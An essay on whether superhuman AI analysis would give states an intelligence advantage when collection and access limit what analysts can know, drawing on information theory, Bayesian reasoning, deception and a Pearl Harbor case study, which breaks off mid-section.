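# Would superhuman AI analysis give an intelligence advantage if collection stayed the limit?

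## How intelligence is produced and where AI enters

In government, intelligence is information that a state gathers and interprets to help its leaders make decisions, much of it about things other states try to hide. *AI and Expertise*, written for the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence by a counterintelligence analyst under the pen name Martin, describes the work as a kind of delegation. Officials cannot sit in on a foreign cabinet meeting or inspect an enemy's missiles in person, so they delegate both collection and analysis to an intelligence service.

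AI has made its most visible gains in the second of these jobs. Current models read, translate, sort and summarise far more material than any staff could. US officials expect them to yield an intelligence advantage, which means knowing facts that matter to a decision and that a rival wants hidden, or knowing them sooner, in time to act. It is unclear how much of that advantage better reasoning can supply by itself. Superhuman analysis, meaning inference faster and more accurate than that of the best human teams, can still draw only on the collected material that the analyst can access.

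### From tasking to use

Textbooks describe intelligence work as a cycle, and an invented case shows the steps. A neighbouring state has announced an autumn army exercise near the border. The prime minister wants to know whether the troops will go home afterwards or cross the border.

Intelligence work begins with tasking, which means deciding what sensors and agents cover next and having the authority to order it. For example, a service watching a neighbouring country's army might order two satellite photographs a day, instead of one a week, of the railway yard nearest the border. It might also assign radio operators to the army's frequencies and send a question to an agent in the country's transport ministry. The satellite then takes fewer photographs of other places.

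Collection means obtaining raw information. For example, a satellite photographs a yard full of flatcars, operators record nine hours of radio talk, and an agent reports that a ministry has cancelled civilian freight until the end of November.

Processing turns this raw material into a form analysts can use. Software counts the vehicles on the flatcars, a translator works through the recordings, and a clerk matches the call signs to known units. This stage does not include drawing conclusions about the neighbour's plans.

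Analysis draws conclusions about what is true or what will happen. The analyst notices that the announced exercise involves two divisions while the call signs point to a third, and that the freight ban runs three weeks past the exercise's last day. She judges an attack more likely than not. In response, the prime minister puts a brigade on alert and asks whether the neighbour has set up field hospitals. His question becomes the next tasking order.

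The government's customs service has a record of the neighbour's army buying a very large quantity of surgical dressings through a trading company. The record is part of the government's holdings, which are everything it has already collected, whether or not a given analyst can see it. The analyst has no access to the record because she cannot search customs files and does not know it exists.

Real services often don't follow these steps so neatly. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, an outlet that publishes former national security officials, points out that in a crisis analysts skip the formal sequence, pull in several sources at once and talk directly to policymakers. *Emergent Intelligence* (2025), an article in the CIA's journal, proposes making this the norm, with collection, analysis and delivery running at the same time. Separating the steps is still useful because failing to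 photograph the railway yard and misreading a photograph of it need different remedies.

### What each kind of source can see

Imagery shows physical objects and changes, such as vehicles, new roads and missile sites. It generally does not show what is under a roof, it covers only the moments when a sensor is pointed at the target, and it does not directly show what a commander intends. It is also no longer rare. Mulligan (2026), in *Espionage in Our AI Future*, notes that anybody can now order commercial satellite pictures with a resolution of about 30 centimetres. Mulligan is a researcher at the RAND Corporation, a US policy institute, and a former CIA case officer, someone who recruits and runs agents.

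Intercepted communications contain people's own words, often in enormous quantities. They don't include anything that nobody transmits, and encryption can make the content unreadable. Hacking can also obtain stored documents, though a computer with no outside connection (an "air-gapped" one) is much harder to hack.

Agents can sometimes collect what machines cannot. Mulligan's examples are information on air-gapped systems and the intentions of foreign leaders. But agents are few and slow, and some of them lie. A dishonest agent could feed names, organisation charts and his own past reports into a language model on his own computer and get back plausible stories to sell. Honest collection can also fail, because a case officer who does not know that a piece of technical gossip is valuable will not report it.

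Public and purchased data include news, social media, company registers and the phone-location records that brokers sell. They are cheap and plentiful, but they lack whatever a government keeps off the record, and anyone can add falsehoods to them.

States can use denial and deception against all four kinds of source, hiding true signs from a rival's collection and planting false ones. In Mulligan's example, officials in a hostile state make important phone calls each day, and the state uses AI to generate ten fake calls for every real one, all indistinguishable from the real thing. Interception captures the content of every call but doesn't show which ones are real. An agent inside the state might know that a certain call took place without knowing what anyone said. Together, the two sources reveal what was said in a real call. With only the recordings, even a brilliant analyst would have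 a one in eleven chance of picking a real call, on Mulligan's assumptions.

### Secrets and mysteries

Some questions have no answer for a source to find. Joseph Nye, a political scientist who chaired the US National Intelligence Council in the 1990s, distinguished secrets from mysteries, and Gregory Treverton, who chaired the council two decades later, based much of his writing on a similar distinction between puzzles and mysteries. A secret is a fact that someone knows and hides, while a mystery is a question whose answer is not yet settled. If a neighbouring country's president has signed an order to attack on 3 November, the order is a secret that a spy or an intercept could in principle reveal. If the president is waiting to see how other countries react, whether the army will attack is a mystery, and even a perfect spy in the president's office could report only that the president has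 not decided.

What better analysis can achieve depends on whether the question concerns a secret or a mystery. An analyst may be able to work out a secret from its traces, such as a freight ban that lasts too long. For a mystery, the most an analyst can offer is a well-judged probability, and more collection helps only by improving knowledge of the factors that will shape the decision.

In *A Revolution in Intelligence Affairs?*, Treverton adds the category of "unknown knowns", facts that a government has but has forgotten or never noticed. The customs record is an example. Treverton expects AI to be most dependable here, and says it should at least stop services from repeatedly overlooking such facts. This assumes the system can search the files that contain them.

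### What AI does in the agencies now

Most of the AI that agencies describe publicly is used for processing. Brown (2024), in *The Incalculable Element*, describes earlier tools that mined data from technical sensors and looked for irregularities in overhead imagery. Current tools do much more. According to a second article in The Cipher Brief, a National Security Agency (NSA) programme identifies speakers and translates speech in more than 90 languages, so that analysts can find the relevant ones among millions of intercepts. Software now does much of the video analysis that people once did by eye, and a CIA system called OSIRIS summarises open sources and answers analysts' questions about them. According to the article, clandestine work and rigorous analysis are harder to speed up.

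The NSA, which intercepts foreign communications, wants AI to help its analysts handle large volumes of data. David Imbordino, the head of the agency's cybersecurity directorate, said in September that "volume has always been a problem", according to Defense One's *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (2026). He expects AI to shorten comparisons of scattered information that now take days or weeks. There is less evidence about Britain. Privacy International's *Artifical Intelligence Agencies*, published in November 2026, concludes only that the British agencies are "likely" using AI to summarise, translate, profile people and find key items in bulk data.

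CIA deputy director Michael Ellis described the agency's use of AI in analysis on 9 April 2026, at an event of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a US think tank. According to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*, he said that the agency had run more than 300 AI projects in 2025 and had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. AI "coworkers" are to help draft key judgments and check drafts against the agency's professional standards, though Ellis said that they "won't do the thinking for our analysts". He expects officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade.

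That first report has attracted more attention than the known facts justify. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) went further than Defense One and described a document produced with no human involvement. Legal Tech Monitor's *The Silent Revolution* (2026), one attendee's account of the speech, calls it a milestone for the Directorate of Operations, the part of the CIA that runs human agents. No other account confirms that detail, but if it is right, the achievement may be smaller than it sounds. Reports from that directorate normally pass on what a source supplied, so writing one is closer to processing than to judging what a rival will do.

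In *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon Web Services Summit* (2026), CIA Director John Ratcliffe announced an "aggressive data sprint" to standardise the agency's data and integrate its holdings. He was in effect describing an access problem, in which the agency has material that its own officers cannot easily find or combine. He also said that only people can decide which path to follow.

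Reorganisation has followed at both agencies. In a June memorandum, the president told the intelligence agencies to buy and deploy AI faster. Collins (2026), in *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI*, cites press reports that the NSA planned a new centre for AI, with the restructuring to start in October and finish in January 2027. By contrast, the most recent report on the CIA, Intelligence Online's *À Langley, John Ratcliffe muscle les opérations au détriment de l'analyse* (11 November 2026), says that Ratcliffe is strengthening operations at the expense of analysis and that analysts have noticed the change in priorities. This is weak evidence of where the CIA's leaders think the limit lies, because "operations" includes covert action as well as collection.

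### Two views of what holds intelligence back

On one view, services already collect more than they can use, so the gains lie in analysis. Kruus, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *Governing Automated Strategic Intelligence*, imagine a country of "CIA analysts in a data-center". They expect models to combine satellite pictures, phone-location traces, social media and documents into a single system that officials can question, and they support the idea with a preliminary experiment on how much current models help. They say the material is already abundant, but there have been too few skilled people to put it together. Treverton likewise thinks it no longer makes sense to put collection first, and cites a 2017 estimate by the US imagery and mapping agency that the data available to its analysts would grow a million-fold in five years.

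Some practitioners who think collection is not the constraint do not think analysis is either. The opinion article in The Cipher Brief says that "we are not constrained by what we can collect", nor by the capacity to analyse it. It attributes the problem to how services set priorities, combine sources and get conclusions to officials in time. The follow-up article in The Cipher Brief says an analyst can receive a machine-made correlation in seconds and then wait hours or days for other agencies to agree to it. If such delays are usual, better AI analysis would mostly add to the findings awaiting agreement.

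The opposing view is that inputs are the limit. Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay made an economic argument for it in "Prediction and Judgment", a 2022 article in the journal International Security. They treat AI as cheap prediction, which means filling in missing information from data. When something becomes cheaper, its complements, the things people use with it, become more valuable, as cheaper cars raise the demand for fuel. The complements of prediction are good data and human judgment about what matters. Good data is often scarce in war and espionage, because the events are rare and the enemy is trying to corrupt the record.

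A more radical form of the argument is that people already come close to the best possible answer on some questions. The economist Noah Smith collects several versions on his blog, Noahpinion. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor attribute much of the error in geopolitical forecasting to chance, which no forecaster can remove, and Clifford Sosin writes that a smarter reasoner "doesn't produce new facts". Smith takes the point seriously but thinks it leaves out a good deal. He argues that machines can run in huge numbers and hold vast amounts of data in working memory, which would help even if no single machine reasoned much better than a clever person. His reply is persuasive in the case of an agency with millions of unread intercepts.

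*From Data to Victory* (Grossman and Goldman, 2026) urges the US military to seek "analytic superiority", but it defines this to include the ability to collect data, and it calls the shortage of good data on warfighting "a fundamental limitation". One of its examples is a system that the NSA deployed in Iraq in 2007 against roadside bombs. The system combined intercepts with satellite images, material from raids and reports from the ground, and it cut the time intelligence took to reach troops from days or weeks to hours or minutes. Much of that gain came from adding sources and processing them close to the fighting, so the case provides little evidence of what better inference alone would have achieved.

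A toy calculation helps locate the disagreement. Suppose a service gets the right answer only if it has collected the decisive fact, the analyst can reach that fact, and the analyst reads it correctly. If the chances of these steps are 30, 60 and 50 percent, each assuming the earlier steps succeeded, the service succeeds 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 9 percent of the time. A perfect analyst would raise that to 18 percent, and perfect collection to 30. If the chances are instead 90, 80 and 20 percent, the service starts at about 14 percent, and a perfect analyst would raise that to 72, but perfect collection only to 16. The binding constraint is the step whose improvement would most raise the chance of success with the others held fixed, so it is collection in the first case and analysis in the second. The calculation is too simple because analysts often work from partial evidence when the decisive fact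 is missing, and how far they can get depends on how much that evidence reveals.

An intelligence advantage is relative, so rivals' capabilities matter too. Mulligan compares the problem to betting on horses. Statistical models made fortunes for the first gamblers who used them in the 1980s, but once every serious bettor had them, the advantage again came from insight that the models lacked. If two states run models of similar quality on the same commercial imagery, neither gains much over the other, and the advantage comes from material that only one of them has.

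### The replay test

Past cases can help identify which step is the bottleneck, a question that general argument will not settle. The method is to imagine a perfect reasoner in the analyst's place and ask whether the result would have changed. This reasoner gives every piece of evidence exactly the weight it deserves, without fatigue, habit or fear of the boss, but does not know the outcome in advance. The test has three versions, which differ in what the reasoner is given. Suppose that in the border case the analyst had expected the troops to go home, but they crossed.

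1. **The same file.** The reasoner gets the photographs, the recordings and the agent's note, and nothing else. If it would have given warning, the fault lay in analysis.
2. **All holdings.** The reasoner also gets everything else the government had collected, including the customs record. If it gives warning only now, the fault lay in access.
3. **All holdings and control of tasking.** The reasoner can also redirect the existing satellites, radio operators and agents, and so could have looked for field hospitals. If warning comes only at this point, the service had the means to find out and pointed them at the wrong things.

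If even the third version fails, either the service had no sensor or agent that could get the fact, or the fact did not exist yet. Superhuman analysis alone corresponds to the first version. The second and third also require changes in who may see which files and who may direct collectors, and a government could deny a machine both.

The test's most familiar weakness is hindsight. After an attack, investigators pick the telling items out of thousands of dull ones, and the pattern then looks obvious. A fair replay has to put the dull items back, along with the signs that pointed the other way. The reasoner should also give a probability instead of a yes or no, since a 40 percent estimate of the chance of attack may have been exactly right on the evidence and still have failed to persuade a prime minister to act. The third version of the test also requires guesswork, because nobody knows what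 a satellite would have photographed if someone had pointed it elsewhere, or whether the other side would have noticed and hidden more.

Giving the old file to an actual AI model does not remove hindsight from famous cases, because the model's training text includes the histories and the official inquiries. A correct "forecast" of a well-known attack may therefore be only recall. Changing the names and dates helps a little, but a capable model may still recognise the events. A test free of hindsight needs questions whose answers did not exist when the model's training ended, which rules out nearly all the historical cases people most want to examine. For those cases the perfect reasoner has to stay a thought experiment, and the verdict can be no more reliable than the surviving record of what was in the file.

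## How much a better analyst can draw from the same evidence

Information theory, the mathematics of signals and uncertainty, sets an exact limit on what a perfect reasoner could do with a given file. Call the fact that a service wants to know X, for example whether the neighbouring army will attack. Y is the file, which depends on X because preparations for an attack leave traces. Z is the analyst's report, which depends on X only through the file. For any chain of this kind, X → Y → Z, the data processing inequality holds:

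I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

I(X;Y) is the mutual information between X and Y, the average amount by which knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X. It is usually measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. Suppose an attack has a 50 percent chance of happening, and the file is right 92 percent of the time, both when an attack is coming and when it isn't. The file then holds about 0.6 bits of information about the attack. A report based only on the file cannot hold more, however well the file is translated, summarised or analysed.

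The same ceiling applies to decisions. Turgeman and Tirer prove in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?* (2025) that if a classifier already makes the best possible use of raw data, processing the data first cannot lower its error rate. In the border example, even the best possible analyst would be wrong 8 percent of the time. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey, gives the more general result that garbling a signal never makes it more useful, whatever the user's goal.

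None of this shows how close today's analysts come to the ceiling. If a tired human draws 0.1 bits from the file, a machine could draw six times as much without any new collection. Mutual information also measures what an observer with unlimited computing power could extract, and no real analyst has that. The chain assumes that the analyst knows nothing relevant beyond the file. An analyst with more computing power or background knowledge could therefore do better.

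### Information that is present but hard to use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. In the mathematical sense the messages contain the opponent's plans, because an unlimited computer could decrypt them, but to anyone else they look like noise. Xu and colleagues therefore measure information relative to V, the set of prediction methods that an observer can actually run. With the letters used above, the usable information that the file gives about the fact is

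I_V(Y→X) = H_V(X) − H_V(X|Y)

where H_V is the uncertainty that remains after the best method in V has done its work, first without the file and then with it. If V contains every possible method, this is ordinary mutual information. If V is smaller, decrypting the messages increases the usable information, although the total has not changed.

The gain can be large where the only obstacle is labour, as with recordings that nobody has had time to translate.

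Some information takes much more computing to extract. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with a row of 32 cells, each holding a 0 or a 1, that all change together by a fixed rule. The researchers applied the rule four times, hid some of the starting cells, and trained a language model to predict the final row from the cells it could see. The model behaved as if it were trying every combination of the hidden cells. Each extra hidden cell doubles the number of combinations, so the computing the model needed rose exponentially. Even with enough computing, the model was left with one bit of uncertainty for each hidden cell, exactly the amount the researchers had withheld.

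Modern encryption relies on a similar gap. A short secret key can generate a very long stream of digits that, as far as cryptographers know, no feasible computer can distinguish from random ones. A reasoner with unlimited computing power would find the key, but a merely superhuman one would find it only if it discovered a flaw in the cipher. Finzi and colleagues also estimate that the amount of structure a model can learn from a fixed set of data levels off as computing power grows, at a point that depends on the amount of data. They criticise the measure Xu and colleagues proposed because it limits the time an observer can spend using a method but ignores the time needed to find one. The measure may therefore count information as usable when nobody could discover how to use it.

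Wars and secret weapons programmes are rare, so analysts have few past cases to learn from, and here processing the data first can help even a strong analyst. Turgeman and Tirer studied a classifier that learns the average appearance of each of two kinds of object from labelled examples. With ten examples of each kind, a thousand measurements per example, and two kinds that are fairly well separated, their approximate formula gives an error rate of about 30 percent. Compressing the thousand measurements to a hundred, while keeping the difference between the two kinds, cuts the error rate to about 10 percent. A classifier given the true averages would be wrong about 2 percent of the time, and compression would not help it. Software can learn the right compression from unlabelled examples, which intelligence services often have in bulk.

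The value of processed information also depends on how much the recipient could have worked out alone. *The opposing informational effects of AI trading* (2026) compares what the same market price reveals to two observers. In its example, the price came to carry about 36 percent more information for an observer with little computing power, but less fresh information for a more capable one. The capable observer could already calculate the public part of the price, so only fresh information was useful to it. A service with excellent analysis would be in much the same position, because any further gains would have to come from facts it did not yet have.

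### What the analyst already knows

Analysts bring knowledge that is not in the file. Suppose a photograph shows refrigerated lorries arriving at a field hospital near the border. An analyst who knows that donated red blood cells keep for only about six weeks, and that armies seldom move blood forward for an exercise, will see a sign of war that an analyst without that knowledge would miss.

General knowledge, K, is a second input. It raises the ceiling on the report to I(X;Y,K), which equals I(X;K) + I(X;Y|K). The first term is what can be learned from that knowledge alone, and the second is what the file adds for someone who has it. A well-read analyst can therefore get more from the same photograph. *One if by Land, Two if by Sea* (2026), a theoretical paper on decision-making, likewise gives common sense a value separate from those of perception and prediction.

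There is a strong case that current AI already has superhuman breadth of knowledge. Language models have been trained on medicine, metallurgy, railway engineering and local news in dozens of languages, which is more than any human team has read. This knowledge helps with interpreting evidence such as the photograph of the lorries. But most of the training material is public, so rivals can use it too, and it does not include secrets such as the orders a foreign general signed this morning, which still have to be collected.

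### One good source and many weak signs

The likelihood ratio measures how far a piece of evidence should move an opinion. It is how many times more probable the evidence is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. In *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, the CIA analyst Jack Zlotnick writes the rule for revising odds as R = P × L, where P is the odds before the evidence arrived, L is the likelihood ratio and R is the revised odds.

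Suppose a service thinks there is a 10 percent chance (odds of 1 to 9) that a country has a hidden weapons programme. Taken together, the evidence it has collected is 4 times as likely if the programme exists as if it doesn't. That raises the odds to 4 to 9, or about 31 percent, and even a perfect reasoner could go no higher. An analyst who reported 80 percent from the same evidence would be making a mistake, even if the programme turned out to exist. If the service had instead recruited an engineer whose report was 50 times as likely if the programme exists, that report alone would have raised the odds to 50 to 9, or about 85 percent.

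Weak signs can also add up. Three items with a ratio of 4 each have a combined ratio of 64, which would raise the same 10 percent to about 88 percent. So a machine that found two overlooked items of that quality in the government's holdings could do as much as the engineer. Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the items are independent under each hypothesis, so three newspaper stories that copy one another count as one item.

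People often draw weaker conclusions than their evidence supports. Zlotnick, in *A Theorem for Prediction*, describes experiments at the University of Michigan in which volunteers judged how strongly each event in an invented crisis pointed to war or peace. When their judgments of the separate events implied odds of 19 to 1 for war, or 95 percent, they typically gave overall odds of 2 to 1, or 67 percent. When those judgments implied 19 to 1 for peace, they gave about 6 to 1. Combining the judgments with simple arithmetic would have closed the gap without new evidence. Researchers later used forecasting tournaments to measure how much of forecasters' error came from noise and how much from missing information.

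The CIA's own trial of the method found less room for improvement. In 1967 it reran the evidence from before the Cuban missile crisis, starting from odds of 10 to 1 against the Soviet Union sending strategic missiles to Cuba. By mid-September 1962 the calculated odds were still 3 to 1 against, which supported the official estimate at the time. So more than eight months of evidence had shifted the odds by a factor of only about 3.3. The odds became even by the end of the first week of October. Some of the evidence was very weak. For example, the analysis gave a likelihood ratio of 1.5 to reported boasts that Cuba would soon gain new strength, and rated those reports only 50 percent reliable.

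The result depends heavily on the starting odds. Starting from even odds, the same evidence would have made missiles about 77 percent likely by mid-September. The people who chose the ratios knew how the crisis had ended. That should have tempted them to exaggerate the warning signs, so the low result is more convincing than a high one would have been.

Even a dramatic sign can have a likelihood ratio near 1. In his article on Bayes' theorem, Zlotnick imagines a large country that has threatened a small neighbour for weeks and then moves troops to the border. By then the only plausible alternative to invasion is extreme pressure, and a government applying such pressure would move troops too. The movement therefore hardly changes the odds of invasion, even though it looks decisive afterwards.

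### How deception removes information

An adversary can use deception to produce the same result. Suppose a service sees loaded troop trains 80 percent of the time when an attack is coming and 20 percent of the time when it is not, so a sighting has a ratio of 4. The adversary can run trains for show until sightings are 80 percent likely even when no attack is coming, or hide the real trains so well that sightings are only 20 percent likely before an attack. Either way the ratio becomes 1, so a sighting leaves the odds of an attack unchanged and further analysis of it will not help.

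Even a modest suspicion of lying can greatly weaken a strong source's evidence. Suppose an honest engineer would report the hidden programme half the time if it existed and 1 percent of the time if it did not, which gives the ratio of 50. Now suppose there is a one-in-five chance that he is a fabricator, as the Iraqi informant codenamed Curveball was before the 2003 war, and that a fabricator would tell the story half the time whether or not the programme existed. If there is no programme, the chance of hearing the story is now 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.108. The ratio falls to 0.5/0.108, about 4.6, and the probability of a programme drops from 85 percent to 34 percent. Checking the engineer's job, travel and contacts could restore much of his value, but that requires more collection.

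Game theory explains why a rational enemy would go to this trouble. Crawford (2001), in *Lying for Strategic Advantage*, uses the example of the 1944 D-Day landings, when the Allies feinted at Calais and attacked Normandy. If both sides are fully rational and messages take no resources to send, the attacker's message about where he will land carries no information and the defender ignores it. Crawford also describes a model by Hendricks and McAfee in which the defender sees a noisy signal of where the attacker has placed his forces. When the signal is informative enough, the attacker randomises his plans enough that the signal reveals nothing. Once the signal is that informative, making it more accurate benefits the attacker.

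Crawford then adds less careful players, some who always believe a message and some who always assume the opposite. Under certain conditions, the feint at Calais now succeeds even against a defender who reasons perfectly. That defender knows the message may be false, but he would lose more by leaving Calais open than by leaving Normandy open, so he guards Calais. If the model is right about D-Day, a superhuman analyst in Berlin might also have recommended guarding Calais.

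Heuer (1981), in *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception*, puts more of the blame on the victim's reasoning. He argues that deception seldom fails when it reinforces what the target already believes, because the target explains away contrary evidence. In his most extreme example, British intelligence tried to discredit one of the German agents it had turned, so that the others would look more trustworthy, but the Germans went on trusting him however blatantly he behaved. Heuer concludes that better collection is often not enough to detect deception. In this case, the Germans already had evidence that was still informative, so a perfect reasoner would have done better.

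How much AI helps depends on how much of the evidence the deceiver controls. If a state stages train movements and radio traffic but overlooks its purchases of surgical dressings, an AI that can search customs files may catch the deception. Comparing more sources makes deception harder. However, *Analytic Abduction* (2026) points out that a sophisticated adversary will anticipate the analysis. The adversary may imitate another actor's known habits, or keep the signs so ambiguous that analysts never settle on an explanation. An adversary with a similar AI model could test its deception on that model first.

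### Why the weakest step can change

A correct warning achieves nothing if nobody acts on it. The toy calculation in the previous section ended with the analyst, so here is a version that includes use:

success = collected × recognised × used

The table shows what happens when one step becomes perfect and the others stay fixed, in one case where the decisive fact is well hidden and another where it is probably in the files but analysts rarely recognise it.

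| Case | Now | Perfect recognition | Perfect collection | Perfect use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well hidden: 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.8 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Buried in the files: 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.8 | 0.072 | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.09 |

Perfecting a step divides the overall chance of success by that step's old probability, so perfecting the weakest step gains the most. The same AI analyst would double the success rate on the hidden fact and multiply it by ten on the buried one. For the buried fact, the weakest step would then be use, at 0.8 compared with 0.9 for collection, so officials who ignore warnings would become the main problem.

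The multiplication works even if the steps are not independent, provided that each probability assumes the earlier steps succeeded. It is more questionable to assume that one step can improve while the others stay the same, because a good analyst also notices what is missing and asks for it. Suppose that in the hidden case perfect analysis also raises the chance of collection from 0.3 to 0.5, by pointing existing sensors at better targets. Success then rises to 0.5 × 1 × 0.8 = 0.40, the same as with perfect collection and ordinary analysts. More than half of the improvement comes from redirecting the sensors, and a government that let the AI read files but did not let it direct sensors would lose that part.

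Deciding what to collect can be a very hard reasoning problem. *What You Earn from What You Learn* (2026) proves that computing the value of perfect information is NP-complete, which roughly means that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. The proof concerns the worst cases, and everyday collection decisions may be easier, but the result suggests that human collection managers are unlikely to choose perfectly. *Value of Information for Argumentation based Intelligence Analysis* (2021) adds that evidence against a hypothesis is worth seeking as well as evidence for it, which helps counter confirmation bias.

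Clever tasking still cannot make an uninformative source valuable. *Search as Computation Allocation* (2026) proves that the decision value of one more observation is at most L × √(I/2), where L is the largest possible loss from a bad decision and I is the information the observation gives about the relevant fact, in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). An observation that gives 0.02 nats can therefore reduce the expected loss by at most a tenth of L. The bound is only an upper limit, because an observation can give a lot of information and still leave the decision unchanged.

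Improving one step can also make another worse. Extra collection may make the important report harder to find among many unimportant ones, and officials may distrust a machine's warning if nobody can explain it. In the hidden case, if recognition became perfect but use fell from 0.8 to 0.4, success would still be 0.3 × 1 × 0.4 = 0.12.

### Events that nobody can predict

For a mystery, such as a decision that a president has not yet made, the limit on what any analyst can infer is low. In the notation above, I(X;Y) may be small even if the file is complete.

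*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) bases its argument on chaos, in which small uncertainties grow exponentially. Weather simulations are useful for several days, but after about 10 days they do worse than a guess from historical averages. Heninger (2023) uses the example of pinball, where uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold with each bounce off a disk. After 12 bounces it has grown about 240 million times, so an error the size of an atom has become the size of a disk. Measuring the launch a thousand times more precisely would extend the prediction by only about four bounces, because four bounces multiply the uncertainty by about 625 (5 × 5 × 5 × 5).

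It is less clear how far this applies to politics. Heninger and Johnson say that single neurons and small networks can behave chaotically, but regard it as partly unsolved whether the whole brain does. They think chaos probably makes some important aspects of human behaviour unpredictable. An analyst who can't predict single events may still be able to estimate how often they happen. For example, the analyst may know that about one in twenty border clashes leads to war without being able to tell which ones will. Such estimates become unreliable if the frequency itself changes unpredictably.

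*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* accepts these limits but argues that they would not stop a machine from outsmarting people. A commenter on *You can't predict a game of pinball* adds that the more someone can control an outcome, the less they need an accurate long-range forecast. This is a good reply, but it applies more to the prime minister than to an analyst, human or machine, who can only read the file. The prime minister can move a brigade to the border so that a sudden attack would fail, whatever the president decides.

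## Pearl Harbor, 1941: were the warnings missed or missing?

Shortly before 8 a.m. on 7 December 1941, aircraft from six Japanese carriers attacked the US Pacific Fleet at Pearl Harbor in Hawaii. They killed more than 2,400 people and sank or damaged 18 ships. American officials had expected war within days, but hardly any expected it to start in Hawaii. Historians still disagree about whether the services misread evidence they held or never had evidence that pointed to Hawaii.

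### What the Americans could read

Japan's foreign ministry enciphered its most important telegrams on a machine the Americans called Purple. US Army codebreakers worked out its mechanism in September 1940. By late 1941 the Army and Navy were solving most Purple messages within hours, according to David Kahn, a historian of codebreaking, in an article republished by HistoryNet. Including messages in simpler diplomatic codes, they translated 50 to 75 telegrams a day, and a few senior officials saw the most important ones under the cover name Magic. The telegrams showed Tokyo's negotiating position but not where the fleet was going, because Japan's diplomats did not know.

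The Japanese navy had its own codes, and the Americans called the main one JN-25. Parker (2013), in *Pearl Harbor Revisited*, a history published by the NSA, explains how it worked. A clerk looked up each word or phrase in a book of about 30,000 five-digit groups. He then took numbers from a second book and added one to each group, digit by digit, without carrying. For example, the group 48213 plus the number 75926 became 13139. To read a message, codebreakers had to strip off the added numbers and then work out what each group meant. They were helped by the fact that the digits of every group in the first book added up to a multiple of three.

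The US Navy was making good progress on JN-25 until Japan replaced the code book on 1 December 1940. For two months Japanese clerks carelessly kept using the old added numbers with the new book, which by Kahn's account gave the Americans the meanings of 2,000 code groups. After that the work slowed, and a year later the codebreakers could understand only 10 to 15 percent of each message. Staffing was part of the reason. In December 1940 the Navy had 36 codebreakers in Washington and could spare two to five for JN-25, and much of its codebreaking effort went to diplomatic telegrams.

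Naval intelligence could still do traffic analysis, working out who was talking to whom without reading the messages. Parker shows that stations in Hawaii and the Philippines used it to follow a large build-up of ships and aircraft for an attack in South-East Asia. But on 1 November the Japanese changed their call signs and the way they addressed messages, and the analysts lost track of the carrier fleet. The Philippine station reported that the main carriers were still in home waters on 26 November, the day the strike force left the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, for Hawaii. The force kept radio silence, and the United States had no agent who knew of the plan and no patrol aircraft over that part of the ocean. According to the National WWII Museum's *US Intelligence Failures at Pearl Harbor*, analysts in Hawaii told the US fleet's commander, Admiral Husband Kimmel, in the last days before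 the attack that they did not know exactly where four of the carriers were.

### Wohlstetter's signals and noise

Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian who worked at RAND, gave the best-known explanation in her 1962 book *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision*. She borrowed the terms "signal" and "noise" from communications engineering. A signal is evidence that points to what the enemy will do, and noise is the mass of irrelevant or misleading evidence around it. She wrote that the United States had relevant material but also had "a plethora of irrelevant" material (reprinted in Zarate and Sokolski, *Nuclear Heuristics*, 2009).

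Several possible signals preceded the attack. In January 1941 the US ambassador in Tokyo passed on a report from Peru's envoy that Japan would open a war with a surprise attack on Pearl Harbor. In September, Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to divide the harbour into areas and report which ships lay in each. In November it asked for these reports twice a week. On the day of the attack, the Americans decrypted an order telling Japan's ambassadors to deliver a final note at 1 p.m. Washington time, 7.30 a.m. in Hawaii. A congressional inquiry concluded in 1946 that intelligence and planning staffs should have considered the harbour messages carefully and sent them to Hawaii. Piacine (1997), in *Pearl Harbor*, quotes this finding but puts most of the blame on commanders, who in his view had enough intelligence and used it badly.

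Wohlstetter stressed that the signals were ambiguous at the time, that some were hard to reconcile with an attack on Hawaii, and that good evidence supported each of the wrong interpretations. Her argument was more cautious than the popular version, in which a sharper analyst would have seen the attack coming. In terms of likelihood ratios, many of the signals she described had ratios not far above 1. A perfect reasoner would have weighed them correctly and might still have thought an attack on the Philippines more likely.

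Her book became the standard account partly because it applies to many other cases. It won the Bancroft Prize for history, the 9/11 Commission cited it prominently, and intelligence officers call the difficulty of picking out signals "the Roberta Wohlstetter problem". Donald Rumsfeld is said to have handed out copies as defence secretary, according to The New York Sun's *Roberta Wohlstetter, 94, Defense Analyst*. The CIA's Northridge took a similar view in *Pearl Harbor*, blaming national stereotypes and wishful thinking for the failure to recognise the warning signs, though he also wrote that nobody suspected the Japanese fleet was there.

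However, Wohlstetter worked from an incomplete record. Navy codebreakers decrypted many of the 1941 naval messages only in 1945 and 1946, and the NSA did not give translations to the National Archives until 1978 and 1979. The noisy record she studied therefore consisted mostly of diplomatic messages, where any clue to the fleet's target was bound to be weak.

### Kahn and Levite on missing evidence

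Kahn (1991), in *The Intelligence Failures of Pearl Harbor*, argued that the evidence was missing. His HistoryNet article restates the case and says, in response to Wohlstetter's thesis, that "there were no true signals". Codebreaking, he reasons, can reveal only what someone has transmitted. Tokyo never told its ambassadors or consuls about the plan, and by his account it never radioed the strike force a message that mentioned Pearl Harbor.

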